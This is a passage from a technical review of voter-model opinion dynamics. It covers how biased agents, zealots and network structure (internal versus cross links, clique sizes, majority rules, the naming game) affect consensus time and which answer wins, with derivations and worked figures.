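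The time rises again because cross links give the smaller clique more weight. In the unbiased model, each answer wins with a probability equal to its degree-weighted share. With almost no cross links, an agent in the small clique has 99 links and an agent in the large one has 899, so the small clique holds 1.2% of the total weight. (Gastner and Ishida give 2%, but their formula yields 1.2%.) Each new cross link adds the same amount to both cliques' totals, a much larger relative gain for the small one. On the complete network, its share reaches 10%.

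The population takes longer to settle on average when the minority wins more often, because runs that the minority wins take much longer than runs that it loses, as in the baseline. Adding cross links makes minority wins more common. It also leads more of the majority's members to change their answers back and forth, even in runs that the majority eventually wins. In an approximation that ignores the delays from scarce cross links, Gastner and Ishida find that the consensus time grows by a factor of 5.4 as the number of cross links rises from one to 90,000, and that almost all of this growth comes from the minority's better chances of winning.

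The best number of cross links balances these two effects. The delay from scarce cross links is proportional to N²/X, and the delay from the minority's extra weight is proportional to X/N. Setting the two equal makes X² proportional to N³, so the best number of cross links grows as N to the power 3/2. Each member of the smaller clique then needs about 20 cross links at 1,000 agents and about 200 at 100,000 agents, while the share of all possible cross links falls from 2% to 0.2%.

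Cliques of equal size have no such minimum. Each holds half the weight however many cross links there are, and adding more only helps. Yerlanov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with their own rule. Complete mixing is often fastest when the groups have similar sizes and start with similar shares of "yes". When the groups differ in size and start far apart, an intermediate amount of contact is fastest because it lets the larger group absorb the smaller one quickly.

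Fast agreement of this kind is bad for the minority, because it happens when the minority gives in quickly. At the number of cross links that gives the fastest consensus, the clique of 100 wins only about 1.4% of runs, compared with 10% on the complete network. In Model II, consensus also becomes faster, but the minority wins more often, so its success must have a different cause.

The two-clique results explain why Model I isn't slower than the random network. Its two groups start with about the same share of "yes", so the remaining cross links only have to keep a gap from opening. These links are also used far more often than cross links between cliques. An agent in Model I has about five neighbours and picks any one of them about once in five turns, whereas a member of a clique of 100 picks its cross link once in 100. At a ratio of 0.5, a gap between the groups would shrink to a third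 of its size in about 3 of the run's roughly 1,470 sweeps. Even at a ratio of 0.95, with only 28 cross links left, this would take about 32 sweeps.

Fewer cross links don't speed up agreement in Model I either. They do so between the unequal cliques by reducing the smaller group's weight. In Model I, the smaller group loses no weight, because a biased agent gains an internal link for every cross link it loses.

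## Internal links or total links: why the two rewirings differ

Biased agents average five links in Model I, the same as in the random network, but 8.6 in Model II at a ratio of 1. The higher total number of links in Model II might explain the whole difference between the two rewirings.

The formulas of Czaplicka and colleagues can't be used to test this, because they assume that an agent's degree is independent of whether it is biased. This holds for the random network and Model I but not for Model II. The calculation below relies only on their copying rule, but it is not theirs.

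### The push along a single link

Without bias, the degree-weighted share of "yes" has no drift, because the expected transfers at the two ends of every active link cancel. Bias prevents them from cancelling, and the resulting drift can be calculated one link at a time.

An agent with k links has k link ends, and the population has μN in total. The degree-weighted share is the fraction of these link ends that belong to agents on "yes".

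On any active link, the copying agent's degree cancels as before. In one update, the expected gain in link ends through the agent on "no" is therefore its copying probability divided by N, and the expected loss through the agent on "yes" is that agent's copying probability divided by N. What remains depends on who is biased:

- If neither agent is biased, both copy with probability 1/2 and nothing remains.
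- If only the agent on "no" is biased, the remainder is (1+v)/2 − 1/2, or v/2. If only the agent on "yes" is biased, it is 1/2 − (1−v)/2, which is also v/2.
- If both are biased, it is (1+v)/2 − (1−v)/2, or v.

Let A be the number of active internal links and C the number of active cross links. Over the N updates of a sweep, "yes" gains v(A + C/2) link ends on average. Dividing by the total number of link ends gives

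push per sweep = v(2A + C) / (2μN).

The five-agent network from the beginning provides a check on the formula. Suppose A and B are biased and start on "yes" while the others start on "no". The internal link is inactive, both cross links are active, and there are ten link ends, so the formula gives v/10. Adding up the possible updates by hand gives the same result.

The quantity 2A + C is the number of active link ends that biased agents hold. An internal link counts twice because both of its ends belong to biased agents, but this doesn't make it more valuable to either agent. A biased agent with five active links adds five to the total, whether those links lead to fellow members or to outsiders.

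### Applying the formula to the two rewirings

In the random network, the biased agents hold 500 of the 5,000 link ends, or 10%. About 37.5% of links are active when the population is evenly split, which makes A about 9 and C about 169. The push is then 0.00019 per sweep, equivalent to moving one average agent to "yes" about every five sweeps.

In Model I at a ratio of 0.5, A rises to about 44 and C falls to about 99. 2A + C stays the same, and so does the push. In Model II at a ratio of 1, A rises to about 77 while C stays at 169. The biased agents now hold 17.2% of all link ends, and the push is 72% stronger.

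How often "yes" wins depends on the strength of the push relative to the random wandering of the share. If the same fraction of every kind of link is active, that fraction scales both equally and cancels out. The earlier formula for the fixation probability still applies, with the biased agents' share of link ends replacing their share of the population. The effective population size again replaces N. It is 833 for the random network and 795 for Model II at a ratio of 1, where degrees are slightly more uneven. β rises from 1.67 to 2.73, and the fixation probability from an even start rises from 0.70 to 0.80. By the same reasoning, consensus should take about 1,300 sweeps, down from 1,470.

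The formula also applies to network changes that nobody has simulated. The last column below is for runs where the 100 biased agents start on "yes" and everyone else starts on "no".

| Network | Link ends held by biased agents | "Yes" wins, even start | "Yes" wins, only biased agents start on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.0% | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Model I, any ratio | 10.0% | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Model II, ratio 0.5 | 13.3% | 0.75 | 0.29 |
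| Model II, ratio 1 | 17.2% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Random, plus 180 internal links | 16.0% | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Random, minus 180 links among unbiased agents | 10.8% | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Random, with 360 links among unbiased agents turned into cross links | 17.2% | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Czaplicka and colleagues plot their simulated probabilities without listing the values, and describe the rise in Model II only as significant. The estimated rise of ten percentage points fits that description, since it is several times what chance would produce in 1,000 runs. The estimate for Model I matches their finding of no significant effect. The formula predicts very little change below the random ratio, where removing all 25 internal links lowers the fixation probability only from 0.70 to 0.68.

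The rows that only add or only remove links bear on their explanation that a compact minority drags along a loosely connected majority. Adding Model II's 180 internal links alone would bring the estimate to 0.79, compared with 0.71 for removing the 180 majority links alone. Loosening the majority helps because it raises the minority's share of all link ends, but it contributes little in this example.

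Compactness has even less effect, as Model I already suggests. The network in the last row of the table would be a sharper test. Its biased agents have no more internal links than in the random network, and the ratio that Czaplicka and colleagues use to describe their networks is 0.14, close to its random value of 0.11. This network should behave much like the random one if compactness drives the result, but "yes" should win 80% of runs if total degree does.

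Internal links do have one advantage, which is that fewer are needed. Reaching 17.2% takes 180 new internal links but 360 new cross links, because only one of a cross link's two ends is in the committed subgroup.

The even start also leaves out part of the effect of degree. When half of each group starts on "yes", the minority's extra links give "yes" no head start and matter only through the push. If only the biased agents start on "yes", the extra links raise their degree-weighted starting share from 10% to 17.2%, and they also push harder from there. The estimate then more than doubles, from 0.19 to 0.40. Without any bias, it would still rise from 0.10 to 0.17. The simulations of the rewired networks all began from an even split, so they don't show this larger effect.

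### When internal links fall silent

All these estimates assume that internal links are active as often as other links. A closed group may not meet that condition. Its members mostly hear one another, so they may soon agree, and a link between two agents that agree pushes nobody. Once all the biased agents give the same answer, A is zero and only the cross links contribute. (For zealots who share an answer, A is zero from the start.)

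Llabrés and colleagues show how this happens in populations with two equal camps that prefer opposite answers. They argue that the total number of active links is not enough to describe these populations, and that the links must be counted separately according to the preferences of the agents at both ends. On random networks, they find that a stronger bias leaves the total unchanged but shifts disagreement from links within the camps to links between them. The number of active links between agents with the same preference is multiplied by 1 − v², a loss of one in 10,000 at v = 0.01 and a quarter at v = 0.5.

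They then let agents link preferentially to their own kind, in simulated networks of 10,000 agents with an average degree of 8. As this tendency grows, the number of active links inside the camps first rises and then falls, because the camps gain internal links but each is active less often. When the camps are almost separate, nearly everyone holds their own camp's preferred answer and hardly any link is active. With a stronger bias, the peak comes at a weaker tendency to link to one's own kind.

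The numbers don't carry over to a biased minority among neutral agents, because two opposed camps pull against each other, while a neutral majority doesn't pull back. The overall pattern probably still holds, so closing a group off should strengthen the push from its internal links up to some point and then weaken it.

Czaplicka and colleagues' networks seem to be well short of that point. A gap between the two groups' shares of "yes" reduces the number of active internal links, but cross links keep closing that gap. In the unbiased two-group model of Yerlanov and colleagues, the gap keeps fluctuating around zero. These fluctuations are smaller in larger populations and grow as contact between the groups becomes rarer. A similar calculation for Model II at a ratio of 1 gives a typical gap of five or six percentage points, which would reduce the number of active internal links by only one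 or two percent.

Even in Model I at a ratio of 0.95, where only 28 cross links remain, the typical gap works out to somewhat under 20 points. A gap of that size would silence roughly 15% of the active internal links and lower the fixation probability from 0.70 to about 0.67. So small a drop would be hard to detect in 1,000 runs, so it is consistent with the flat result for Model I.

The estimate could also be slightly too low. When an agent copies a neighbour, the link between them becomes inactive. That link is a much larger share of the total for an agent with two or three links than for an agent with nine. Well-linked agents therefore tend to have a larger fraction of active links, which would favour the biased agents in Model II. Neither error looks large at v = 0.01, but with a strong bias it would be much harder to defend the assumption that active links are evenly spread.

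### Choosing agents in a fixed network

The opposite experiment keeps the links fixed and varies which agents are biased. If links among biased agents mattered in their own right, the best agents to bias should be ones that are well linked to one another. Petsinis and colleagues study this choice in their positional voter model, where "yes" starts with one random agent and a planner may bias k agents toward it.

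Their copying rule is slightly different. An unbiased agent copies a random neighbour. A biased agent counts every neighbour on "yes" as 1 + δ neighbours, where δ is the strength of the bias. With one neighbour on each side, it picks "yes" with probability (1+δ)/(2+δ), or 0.524 for δ = 0.1. If all its neighbours say "no", the bias has no effect and the agent switches to "no" as an unbiased agent would, whereas a biased agent in Czaplicka and colleagues' model resists even then.

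When δ is very small, the fixation probability is 1/N plus a gain proportional to δ. Petsinis and colleagues prove that this gain is a sum of scores, one for each biased agent. An agent's score is large if the agent has a lot of weight in the unbiased model and its neighbours disagree with one another for much of an unbiased run. The score doesn't depend on whether other biased agents are nearby, so the planner only has to calculate every agent's score from a set of linear equations and pick the k agents with the highest scores.

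The scores are separate because each agent's bias changes the run only slightly. One biased agent can alter another's opportunities, but this is a small change to an already small effect, so it is proportional to δ² and does not appear in the first-order gain.

The same argument works for the push formula. Every run ends with a share of zero or one, so the fixation probability equals the starting degree-weighted share plus the total expected push over the run. When v is very small, the active links can be counted in an unbiased run, so each biased agent contributes v/(2μN) times the number of its active links, summed over all sweeps. Adjacency between biased agents again adds nothing at this order.

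The running example isn't quite in that regime. The first-order estimate is 0.71 for the random network, close to 0.70, but 0.84 for Model II at a ratio of 1, compared with 0.80 from the full formula. Most of that difference comes from the fact that a probability can't keep rising in proportion to the push, not from who is linked to whom.

### Rings, where every agent has the same score

On a ring, every agent has two neighbours and all positions are equivalent. All scores are therefore equal, so to first order any k agents are as good as any others. Only the terms in δ² and beyond can separate one arrangement from another. In the ring example of Petsinis and colleagues, adjacent biased agents are best under weak bias and spaced ones are best under strong bias. Since every agent has the same degree, the example shows an effect of adjacency that degree can't explain.

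Under weak bias, the effect is tiny. In the paper's example of a ring of four agents with δ = 0.1, the fixation probability is 0.25 if nobody is biased, 0.2619 if two opposite agents are, and just over 0.274 if all four are. Biasing the second pair slightly more than doubles the gain, so biased agents reinforce one another a little. The paper gives no figure for two adjacent biased agents, but solving the same equations yields 0.26198, compared with 0.26194 for two opposite ones. Detecting that difference reliably would take about a billion simulated runs of each arrangement.

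A related result could easily be mistaken for evidence that internal links matter. Durocher, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *Invasion Dynamics in the Biased Voter Process*, make everyone biased and choose who starts on "yes". For networks where all N agents have the same degree d, they show that a weak bias adds to the fixation probability an amount proportional to

k(N−k)/(2N) − a/(2dN),

where k is the number of agents starting on "yes" and a is the number of links active at the start. Clustered starters leave fewer links active, so they do best, and here the arrangement matters even to first order. But with 100 starters among 1,000 agents of degree 5, the first term is 45 and the second can't exceed 0.05. Clustering changes the gain by about a tenth of a percent at most. Finding the best starters is nevertheless NP-hard, even if every agent has only three links.

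### Strong bias favours fewer internal links

When δ grows without limit, a biased agent adopts "yes" as soon as any neighbour has it. Petsinis and colleagues analyse this case for networks where every agent has the same degree and counts as its own neighbour (a "self-loop"), so it sometimes picks itself and keeps its answer. A biased agent on "yes" therefore always has at least one neighbour on "yes", itself, and never switches. Once any biased agent adopts "yes", consensus on "yes" is certain.

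The remaining risk is that the first "yes" dies out before it reaches a biased agent. Suppose it starts with an unbiased agent whose neighbours are all biased. It spreads if any of them takes a turn before the agent itself switches back, and the odds of this are d to 1, where the degree d includes the self-loop. If every unbiased agent is in this position, the fixation probability is

(k/N + d) / (1 + d),

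and no other choice of k agents does as well. On a ring with self-loops, d is 3. Biasing every other agent therefore makes "yes" win 87.5% of the time from a single random starter, however long the ring is.

The condition above requires the biased agents to form a vertex cover, a set of agents that touches every link in the network, so that no link joins two unbiased agents. When all agents have the same degree, any k biased agents have the same total number of link ends. Each internal link uses two of those ends, which leaves one more link that no biased agent touches. The best set under strong bias is therefore one with as few internal links as possible.

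Whether an internal link helps more than a cross link depends on the self-loops. On a ring of four without them, solving the equations for unlimited bias gives 0.55 for two adjacent biased agents and 0.49 for two opposite ones. Two adjacent biased agents on "yes" each hear a "yes" from the other and never switch, whereas an isolated one switches when both its neighbours say "no". With self-loops the order reverses, to 0.83 for adjacent agents and 0.875 for opposite ones. An internal link can thus protect agents that couldn't otherwise keep their answer, which a cross link can't do. For agents that can keep their answer without help, a link to an outsider is more useful.

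### Hard to optimise, easier to approximate

Petsinis and colleagues show that the planner's problem is NP-hard, both for unlimited bias and for finite bias in general. They derive this from the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard even when all degrees are equal. With self-loops and unlimited bias, though, the benefit of adding a given biased agent never grows as others are added, so a planner who repeatedly adds the agent that helps most is guaranteed at least 63% of the best possible fixation probability. With finite bias the benefit can grow, as the ring of four shows, so there is no such guarantee.

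The study compared how well seven ways of choosing which agents to bias work in practice, using 100 real social and community networks of 20 to 130 agents. In each network, 10%, 30% or 50% of the agents were biased. The agents were chosen in one of these ways: at random, by degree, by one of three measures of centrality, by repeatedly adding the agent that helped most, or by repeatedly adding the agent that touched the most links not yet touched by a chosen agent. The last method is an approximate search for a vertex cover.

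Under very weak bias, choosing agents by degree or by links touched worked better than using the centrality measures, and random choice did badly. Under very strong bias, the two step-by-step methods were best at every budget. When half of the agents were biased, it mattered less which ones were chosen, and a random set typically reached at least 95% of the best result.

The tests measure the value of internal links only indirectly, because none of the seven methods picks agents for their links to one another. But two of the methods differ only in how they count internal links. Choosing by degree maximises the number of link ends that the biased agents hold, so it counts an internal link twice, as the push formula does. Choosing by links touched counts every link once, internal or not. Choosing by degree does well when the bias is weak, and choosing by links touched is among the best methods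 when the bias is strong. We would expect this if an internal link is worth two cross links to a weakly biased group, but loses that advantage as the bias grows and the members stop disagreeing with one another.

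## Agents that never change their answer

Llabrés and colleagues note that at v = 1, a biased agent becomes a zealot once it holds its preferred answer. Links between zealots have no effect, so deleting them all would leave every run unchanged. Neither zealot ever updates, so no answer travels along the link between them. A movable agent, meaning any agent that isn't a zealot, picks from its own neighbours, and the links those neighbours have with one another don't affect its choice.

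This changes how the two rewirings affect consensus. Suppose the 100 biased agents in the networks of Czaplicka and colleagues were zealots for "yes". In the random network, a movable agent picks a zealot in about 10% of its turns. Model I turns cross links into internal ones, which lowers that share to 5.9% at a ratio of 0.5, so consensus should take roughly 1.7 times as long. Model II raises the share slightly, to 10.9% at a ratio of 1. The increase comes entirely from removing 180 links among the movable agents, because the 180 links added among the zealots have no effect. With weakly biased agents, by contrast, Model I did no harm, and the added internal links produced most of the benefit of Model II.

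If agents impose their answers instead of copying others, internal links hinder the spread of the zealots' answer. A zealot with nine internal links and one link outside the subgroup spends nine turns in ten on agents that already agree with it.

### One camp of zealots

Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Breaking co-existence* that a single zealot guarantees consensus on its answer in a finite connected network. The only open question is how long that takes.

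On a complete network, the time follows from a short calculation. Take z zealots and n movable agents, N in total, and let m of the movable agents be on "no". One of them switches to "yes" if the draw lands on it (probability m/N) and it picks one of the N−m agents on "yes". A switch back requires drawing one of the n−m movable agents on "yes", which must then pick one of the m on "no". The exchanges among movable agents cancel on average, which leaves only the zealots' contribution, a net loss for "no" of mz/N agents per sweep. The average number of holdouts therefore shrinks by a fraction z/N per sweep. If all the movable agents start on "no", it falls to one after about

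(N/z) ln(n) sweeps.

For 100 zealots among 1,000 agents, this is 10 × ln 900, or 68 sweeps.

The estimate is somewhat too high, because an average of one holdout after 68 sweeps comes from many runs with none left and a few with several. Tracing the answers backwards, as in the derivation for two cliques, gives the exact average. One trail starts from each of the n movable agents, and a trail also ends when it reaches a zealot. With k trails left, the average wait until one disappears is N/(k(k+z−1)) sweeps. Summing these waits from k = 1 to n gives 51 sweeps for 100 zealots, 313 for 10 and about 1,640 for one. The logarithmic estimate for a single zealot is 6,900 sweeps, so it is only useful when there are many zealots.

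The same 100 agents with a bias of v = 0.01 win 21% of runs from this start, and their runs last 750 sweeps on average. Copying is half as likely in that model, so the zealots' 51 sweeps should be doubled to 102 for a fair comparison. The zealots still finish in about a seventh of the time, and they win every run.

All of this assumes that every movable agent hears every zealot. Suppose instead that the 900 movable agents are all linked to one another but each is linked to only one zealot. Each then hears a zealot once in 900 turns, as if the population contained a single zealot linked to everyone, and consensus takes about 1,480 sweeps instead of 51. The figure is the same whether the 100 zealots have no links among themselves or all 4,950 possible ones.

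### How far one zealot reaches

In early usage, a "zealot" could still change its answer. Mobilia (2003), in *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, placed one zealot on an infinite grid. It copies its neighbours like every other agent, but it can also return to "yes" on its own. All agents start with an equal chance of either answer.

On a line or a flat grid, every agent's chance of being on "yes" approaches one, but very slowly. The gap shrinks as one over the square root of time on the line and as one over the logarithm of time on the grid. In three dimensions, agents farther from the zealot are less likely to end up on "yes", and not every agent's chance approaches one. With one of the return rates Mobilia used, an agent three steps from the zealot in one direction and one step in another ends up on "yes" with probability 0.517.

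The difference arises because an answer, traced backward, follows a random walk. On a line or a flat grid, that walk is certain to reach the zealot eventually, but in three dimensions it may never do so. The long-run result on the line and the flat grid barely depends on how readily the zealot returns to "yes", as long as it does so at all.

A single zealot always wins over a finite population, but not quickly. Mobilia estimates that the time it needs grows with population size just as consensus time does without a zealot, so adding one may not make agreement much faster.

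### Two opposed camps

Zealots never change their answers, so if even one says "no" while another says "yes", consensus is impossible. The movable agents may all agree for a while, but any of them can still hear the other answer from a zealot and switch. The population therefore has no final state, and it is more useful to describe how often it is in each state. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) studies this case.

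For a complete network, Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *The multi-allelic Moran process as a multi-zealot voter model*, give the exact distribution. With a zealots on "yes", b zealots on "no" and n movable agents, let π(k) be the long-run probability that exactly k movable agents are on "yes". In the long run, moves from k to k+1 must be as frequent as moves back, so

π(k) · (n−k)(k+a) = π(k+1) · (k+1)(n−k−1+b).

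The left side counts the ways in which a movable agent on "no" can pick someone on "yes", and the right side counts the reverse. Starting from k = 0 and applying this repeatedly gives

π(k) = C(a+k−1, k) · C(b+n−k−1, n−k) / C(a+b+n−1, n),

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x.

With one zealot on each side, the population drifts through all possible splits, each equally likely. With more zealots, the share on "yes" stays closer to its average of a/(a+b). In a population of 1,000, 60 zealots against 40 keep an average of 60% of the movable agents on "yes", with typical swings of about 5 percentage points. Six zealots against four give the same average, with swings of about 15 points. Mobilia and colleagues show that the size of the swings depends on the number of zealots and hardly at all on the number of other agents. They also expect the time it takes the population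 to move a given distance from an even split to grow exponentially with the number of zealots.

A single opposing zealot can make unanimity rare, even when heavily outnumbered. With 100 zealots for "yes", one for "no" and 899 movable agents, only about nine movable agents answer "no" on average, but by the formula all 899 agree on "yes" just 10% of the time.

The swings matter if the population votes at the end. In *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026), committed leaders disagree about a question with a correct answer, and everyone else listens to both the leaders and one another. With three leaders who are right and two who are wrong, in a large complete network where agents only copy, each agent is right 60% of the time and the majority about 69% of the time. If the agents listened only to the leaders, their errors would be independent and the majority would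 almost always be right. Copying one another makes them more likely to be wrong at the same time. In the paper's simulations, networks dominated by hubs make this worse, while rings and small-world networks (mostly local links plus a few long ones) keep the errors more independent.

### The random-walk rule

On other networks, the backward trail gives each movable agent's long-run chance of being on "yes". The trail is a walk that starts at the agent and moves to a random neighbour at each step until it meets a zealot. The agent's chance of being on "yes" is the probability that this zealot says "yes". Equivalently, each movable agent's chance is the average of its neighbours' chances, with zealots' chances fixed at one or zero. *Opinion Fluctuations and Disagreement in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) has the same averaging rule for expected opinions in a model where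 opinions are numbers. When stubborn agents disagree in that model, the other agents' actual opinions keep fluctuating and never reach consensus.

The walk stops at the first zealot it reaches, so it never crosses a link between two zealots. But the zealots' positions in the network can matter a great deal.

Suppose seven agents are in a line, numbered 1 to 7, and agent 4 is a zealot for "no". Making two others zealots for "yes" leaves four movable agents. The best adjacent pair to choose is 2 and 3 (or its mirror image, 5 and 6). With 2 and 3, agent 1 hears only agent 2, so in the long run it is always on "yes". Every walk from 5, 6 or 7 reaches agent 4 before either "yes" zealot, so those three are always on "no". On average, a quarter of the movable agents are on "yes".

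If the same two zealots move to the ends of the line, the chances that agents 2, 3, 5 and 6 answer "yes" become 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, an average of one half. Placing the zealots at 3 and 5 puts all four movable agents on "yes" permanently, because the opponent can no longer reach them. The zealots need to stand between the opponent and the agents it would otherwise influence. Separating the zealots from each other isn't enough. Agents 1 and 3 aren't linked, but as zealots they do no better than 2 and 3.

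The best positions for zealots are sometimes adjacent. Suppose two linked hubs each have five other neighbours, including one zealot for "no". Zealots for "yes" on both hubs keep all eight movable agents at "yes". If one of them moves from its hub to one of that hub's outer neighbours, the movable agents' average support for "yes" falls to 0.83. The adjacent pair does better because both hubs are good positions, and cutting the link between them would not change the pair's result.

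The rule gives each agent's chance of holding a given answer, but not how often agents agree with one another. Mobilia and colleagues put one zealot from each camp on a square grid. When the two were neighbours, their influences largely cancelled at a distance, and the population spent much of its time near consensus on one answer or the other. When they were as far apart as possible, the population was split much more evenly. In both cases, each answer's long-run average share was half.

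### Choosing where to put zealots

*Towards control of opinion diversity by introducing zealots* proves that if zealots are placed uniformly at random, the expected average on any connected network is a/(a+b), the same as on a complete network. This follows from the random-walk rule, because the first zealot a walk meets is equally likely to be any of the a + b zealots, and so says "yes" with probability a/(a+b).

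*Towards control of opinion diversity by introducing zealots* (2020) uses this result to calculate how many zealots to add to a polarised group so that its average opinion reaches a chosen value.

Choosing the best positions for zealots is NP-hard, according to *Targeting influence in a harmonic opinion model* (2024). But adding a zealot for "yes" never lowers the average chance of "yes", and each addition helps less the more such zealots there already are. Adding the most useful zealot at each step therefore again guarantees at least 63% of the best possible result. Hunter and Zaman (2022), in *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents*, found the same property for the mean opinion and tested this step-by-step method on Twitter networks.

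The gains diminish because a new zealot helps only when a walk ends at it that would otherwise have ended at an opponent, and some of those walks already end at existing zealots. Reinforcement can help biased agents of finite strength, but it has no effect on zealots because they never change their answer. For the same reason, a campaigner would never spend effort on perfect zealots, as *Zealotry and Influence Maximization in the Voter Model* (2020) points out.

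Giving zealots a wider audience can have more effect than adding zealots. Braha and de Aguiar consider random networks in which every movable agent hears all the zealots but only a few other movable agents. With five movable neighbours each and one zealot per camp, an agent picks a zealot in two turns out of seven, compared with about one in 500 on a complete network of 1,000. In a rough calculation that ignores local clusters of agreement, each zealot then has the effect of about 200 zealots on the complete network. The population stays within a few percentage points of an even split instead of drifting through all possible splits.

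### Opposed groups that can still be moved

Two opposed groups can prevent agreement even if their members aren't zealots. In the partisan voter model, where half the movable agents prefer each answer, the population reaches consensus only through a rare fluctuation. *Heterogeneous Voter Models* (Masuda, Gibert and Redner, 2010), which introduced the model, argues that the average time to consensus grows exponentially with the number of agents, and its simulations with v = 0.05 and v = 0.15 are consistent with this.

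The delay arises because many agents holding the leading answer prefer the other one. When "yes" is ahead, these agents switch back to "no" easily, while most of those still on "no" prefer it and are hard to persuade. This pulls the population back toward an even split, where an agent holds its preferred answer with probability (1+v)/2.

Zealots on one side can break the deadlock. Kitching and colleagues added them to the partisan model on a complete network and found that enough of them bring even an infinite population to consensus, whatever the bias strength below one. From their equations, the share required works out at

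2v²/(1+v²).

The threshold is 2% of the population at v = 0.1 and 40% at v = 0.5, so 10% zealots is enough if v is below about 0.23. With fewer zealots than the threshold, a finite population still ends on their answer, but it can take an extremely long time.

Internal links matter again for these movable groups. In the networks of Llabrés and colleagues, each new agent links to four existing ones, favouring those with many links. A parameter h sets how strongly it also favours agents with its own preference. At h = 1/2, preferences don't affect which links form, and at v = 0.1 about 55% of agents hold their preferred answer, compared with nearly all when the groups are almost separate. When agents link mainly to the opposite group, fewer hold their preferred answer. With a strong bias, these networks also have very many active links, because neighbours with opposite preferences keep disagreeing.

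Stronger bias therefore increases disagreement, measured by the number of active links, when agents mostly link to the other group and reduces it when they mostly link to their own. In nearly separate groups, even weakly biased agents behave much like zealots because they rarely hear anything that could change their answer. Links within a group help its agents keep their answer but don't help them persuade anyone outside the group.

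## When an agent needs several neighbours to change its mind

In the voter model, an agent with twice as many disagreeing neighbours is twice as likely to switch. Many people and language models seem to ignore a lone dissenter but give way to a crowd. Agreeing neighbours help such an agent keep its answer much more than they help an agent in the voter model, so the voter model may understate how much internal links help a subgroup whose members can still change their answers.

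Under a majority rule, an agent adopts the answer that most of its neighbours give. Under a threshold rule, which is more general, it switches once a fixed number of neighbours disagree. *The emergence of consensus* (Baronchelli, 2018) distinguishes simple contagion, where one contact can change an agent's state, from complex contagion, which takes several contacts. The voter model is an example of simple contagion.

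### One agent with six neighbours

Take an agent on "yes" with six neighbours, and call the neighbours that also say "yes" its allies. The table gives its chance of switching to "no" at its next turn. Under the threshold rule in the table, it switches if at least two neighbours disagree. Under the majority rule it takes four, because the agent keeps its answer in a tie. The last column uses the noisy majority rule of Suchecki, Scharnhorst and Hołyst (2010), in *Highly connected*, which gives

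probability of "yes" = 1/(1 + e^(−2h/T)),

where h is the number of neighbours on "yes" minus the number on "no", and T is the amount of noise, here 2.

| Allies | Voter model | Two must disagree | Majority | Noisy majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
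| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |

In the voter model, every ally lowers an agent's chance of switching by one sixth. Under the majority rule, the first two allies have no effect, the third reduces the chance to zero, and further allies matter only if the agent loses others. Noise makes this drop more gradual, but it is still steeper than in the voter model. Going from two allies to four cuts the chance from 0.88 to 0.12, compared with 0.67 to 0.33 in the voter model.

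The same arithmetic makes outsiders harder to persuade. Suppose the subgroup has 12 cross links, all to outsiders who have six neighbours each and otherwise hear only "no". If the links go to 12 different outsiders and each takes one turn, two of them convert on average under the voter model. If the links go to three outsiders, four links each, the average is still two. Under the majority rule, nobody converts in the first case and all three outsiders convert in the second.

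Model I, which replaced cross links with internal ones, made no significant difference in the voter model, but it should make one under a majority rule. Suppose all 100 members start on "yes" and everyone else on "no", and consider the agents with exactly five links. In the random network, fewer than 1% of such members have the three allies they need to keep their answer. In Model I at a ratio of 0.5, about 44% do. But the share of five-link outsiders with at least three members among their neighbours falls from 0.9% to 0.2%. The rewiring helps members keep their answer but makes outsiders less likely to adopt it, so deadlock seems more likely than victory. Members may not hold out for long either, since each one that switches leaves its fellow members nearby with one fewer ally.

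Under a strict majority rule, a group that agrees will never change its answer if every member has at least half its links inside the group. This applies to clusters of outsiders too, so a tight enough cluster on "no" stops "yes" from spreading further. Czaplicka and colleagues attributed their results to a closed minority facing an open majority, but that explanation suits a majority rule better than the copying rule they simulated.

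### Two groups that start in disagreement

Suchecki and colleagues study two linked groups under the noisy rule, one starting entirely on "yes" and the other entirely on "no". No agent is biased or committed, so apart from their starting answers, the groups differ only in size and links.

The two answers can coexist for a long time if there are few cross links and little noise. With more of either, one group switches and the whole population settles on the other group's answer, apart from occasional deviations. With too much noise, neither group sticks to any answer. A smaller group can therefore keep its answer by having little contact with the larger one. To spread that answer to the whole population, it needs enough contact or noise to make one group switch, and the larger group must switch first.

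Which group that is depends on what Suchecki and colleagues call strength, the average squared degree within a group divided by the average degree. If all members have about the same degree (number of links), strength is roughly equal to that degree, whatever the group's size. Hubs raise it. In the networks they simulated, where new agents are more likely to link to agents that already have many links, strength also grows slowly with group size.

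In their simulations, 100 agents averaging six internal links compete with a group of varying size averaging four, with 100 links between the two groups. Against 100 opponents, the better-linked group usually wins (its strength is 9.4 against 7.6). Against 702 opponents, the strengths are nearly equal and each side wins about half of the 1,000 runs, so two extra links per agent, on average, make up for being outnumbered seven to one. Against 10,000 opponents, the better-linked group usually loses.

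I would read the comparison with 10,000 opponents cautiously because the number of cross links stayed at 100. Each member of the small group had one cross link on average, while the largest group had one for every hundred agents and so was under much less pressure. The small group was also more exposed than its 702 opponents, which makes its draw against them more impressive.

However, the simulations don't separate the effect of internal links from that of total links, because the better-linked group had more of both, as did the biased agents in Model II. The six-neighbour example gives a reason to expect internal links to matter in their own right under this rule, but testing this would require two groups whose agents have the same number of total links but different shares of internal ones.

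### The naming game

Researchers have studied committed minorities most closely in the naming game, a model of how a population settles on a word or another convention. An agent can remember more than one answer. At each step, a speaker tells a listener one of the answers it remembers, chosen at random. If the answer is new to the listener, it adds the answer to its memory. If the listener already knows the answer, both agents forget all others. With two possible answers, an agent holds "yes", holds "no", or is undecided between them, so it needs at least two conversations to switch from "no" to "yes".

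Baronchelli points out that a minority without any committed members always has some chance of winning in the voter model, whereas in a large population playing the naming game, the larger camp wins because its lead grows at a rate proportional to the lead's size. A minority can overturn an established answer quickly only if enough of its members never change their answer. *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks* (Zhang, Lim and Szymanski, 2012) puts this critical mass of committed members at 9.79% of the population on a complete network.

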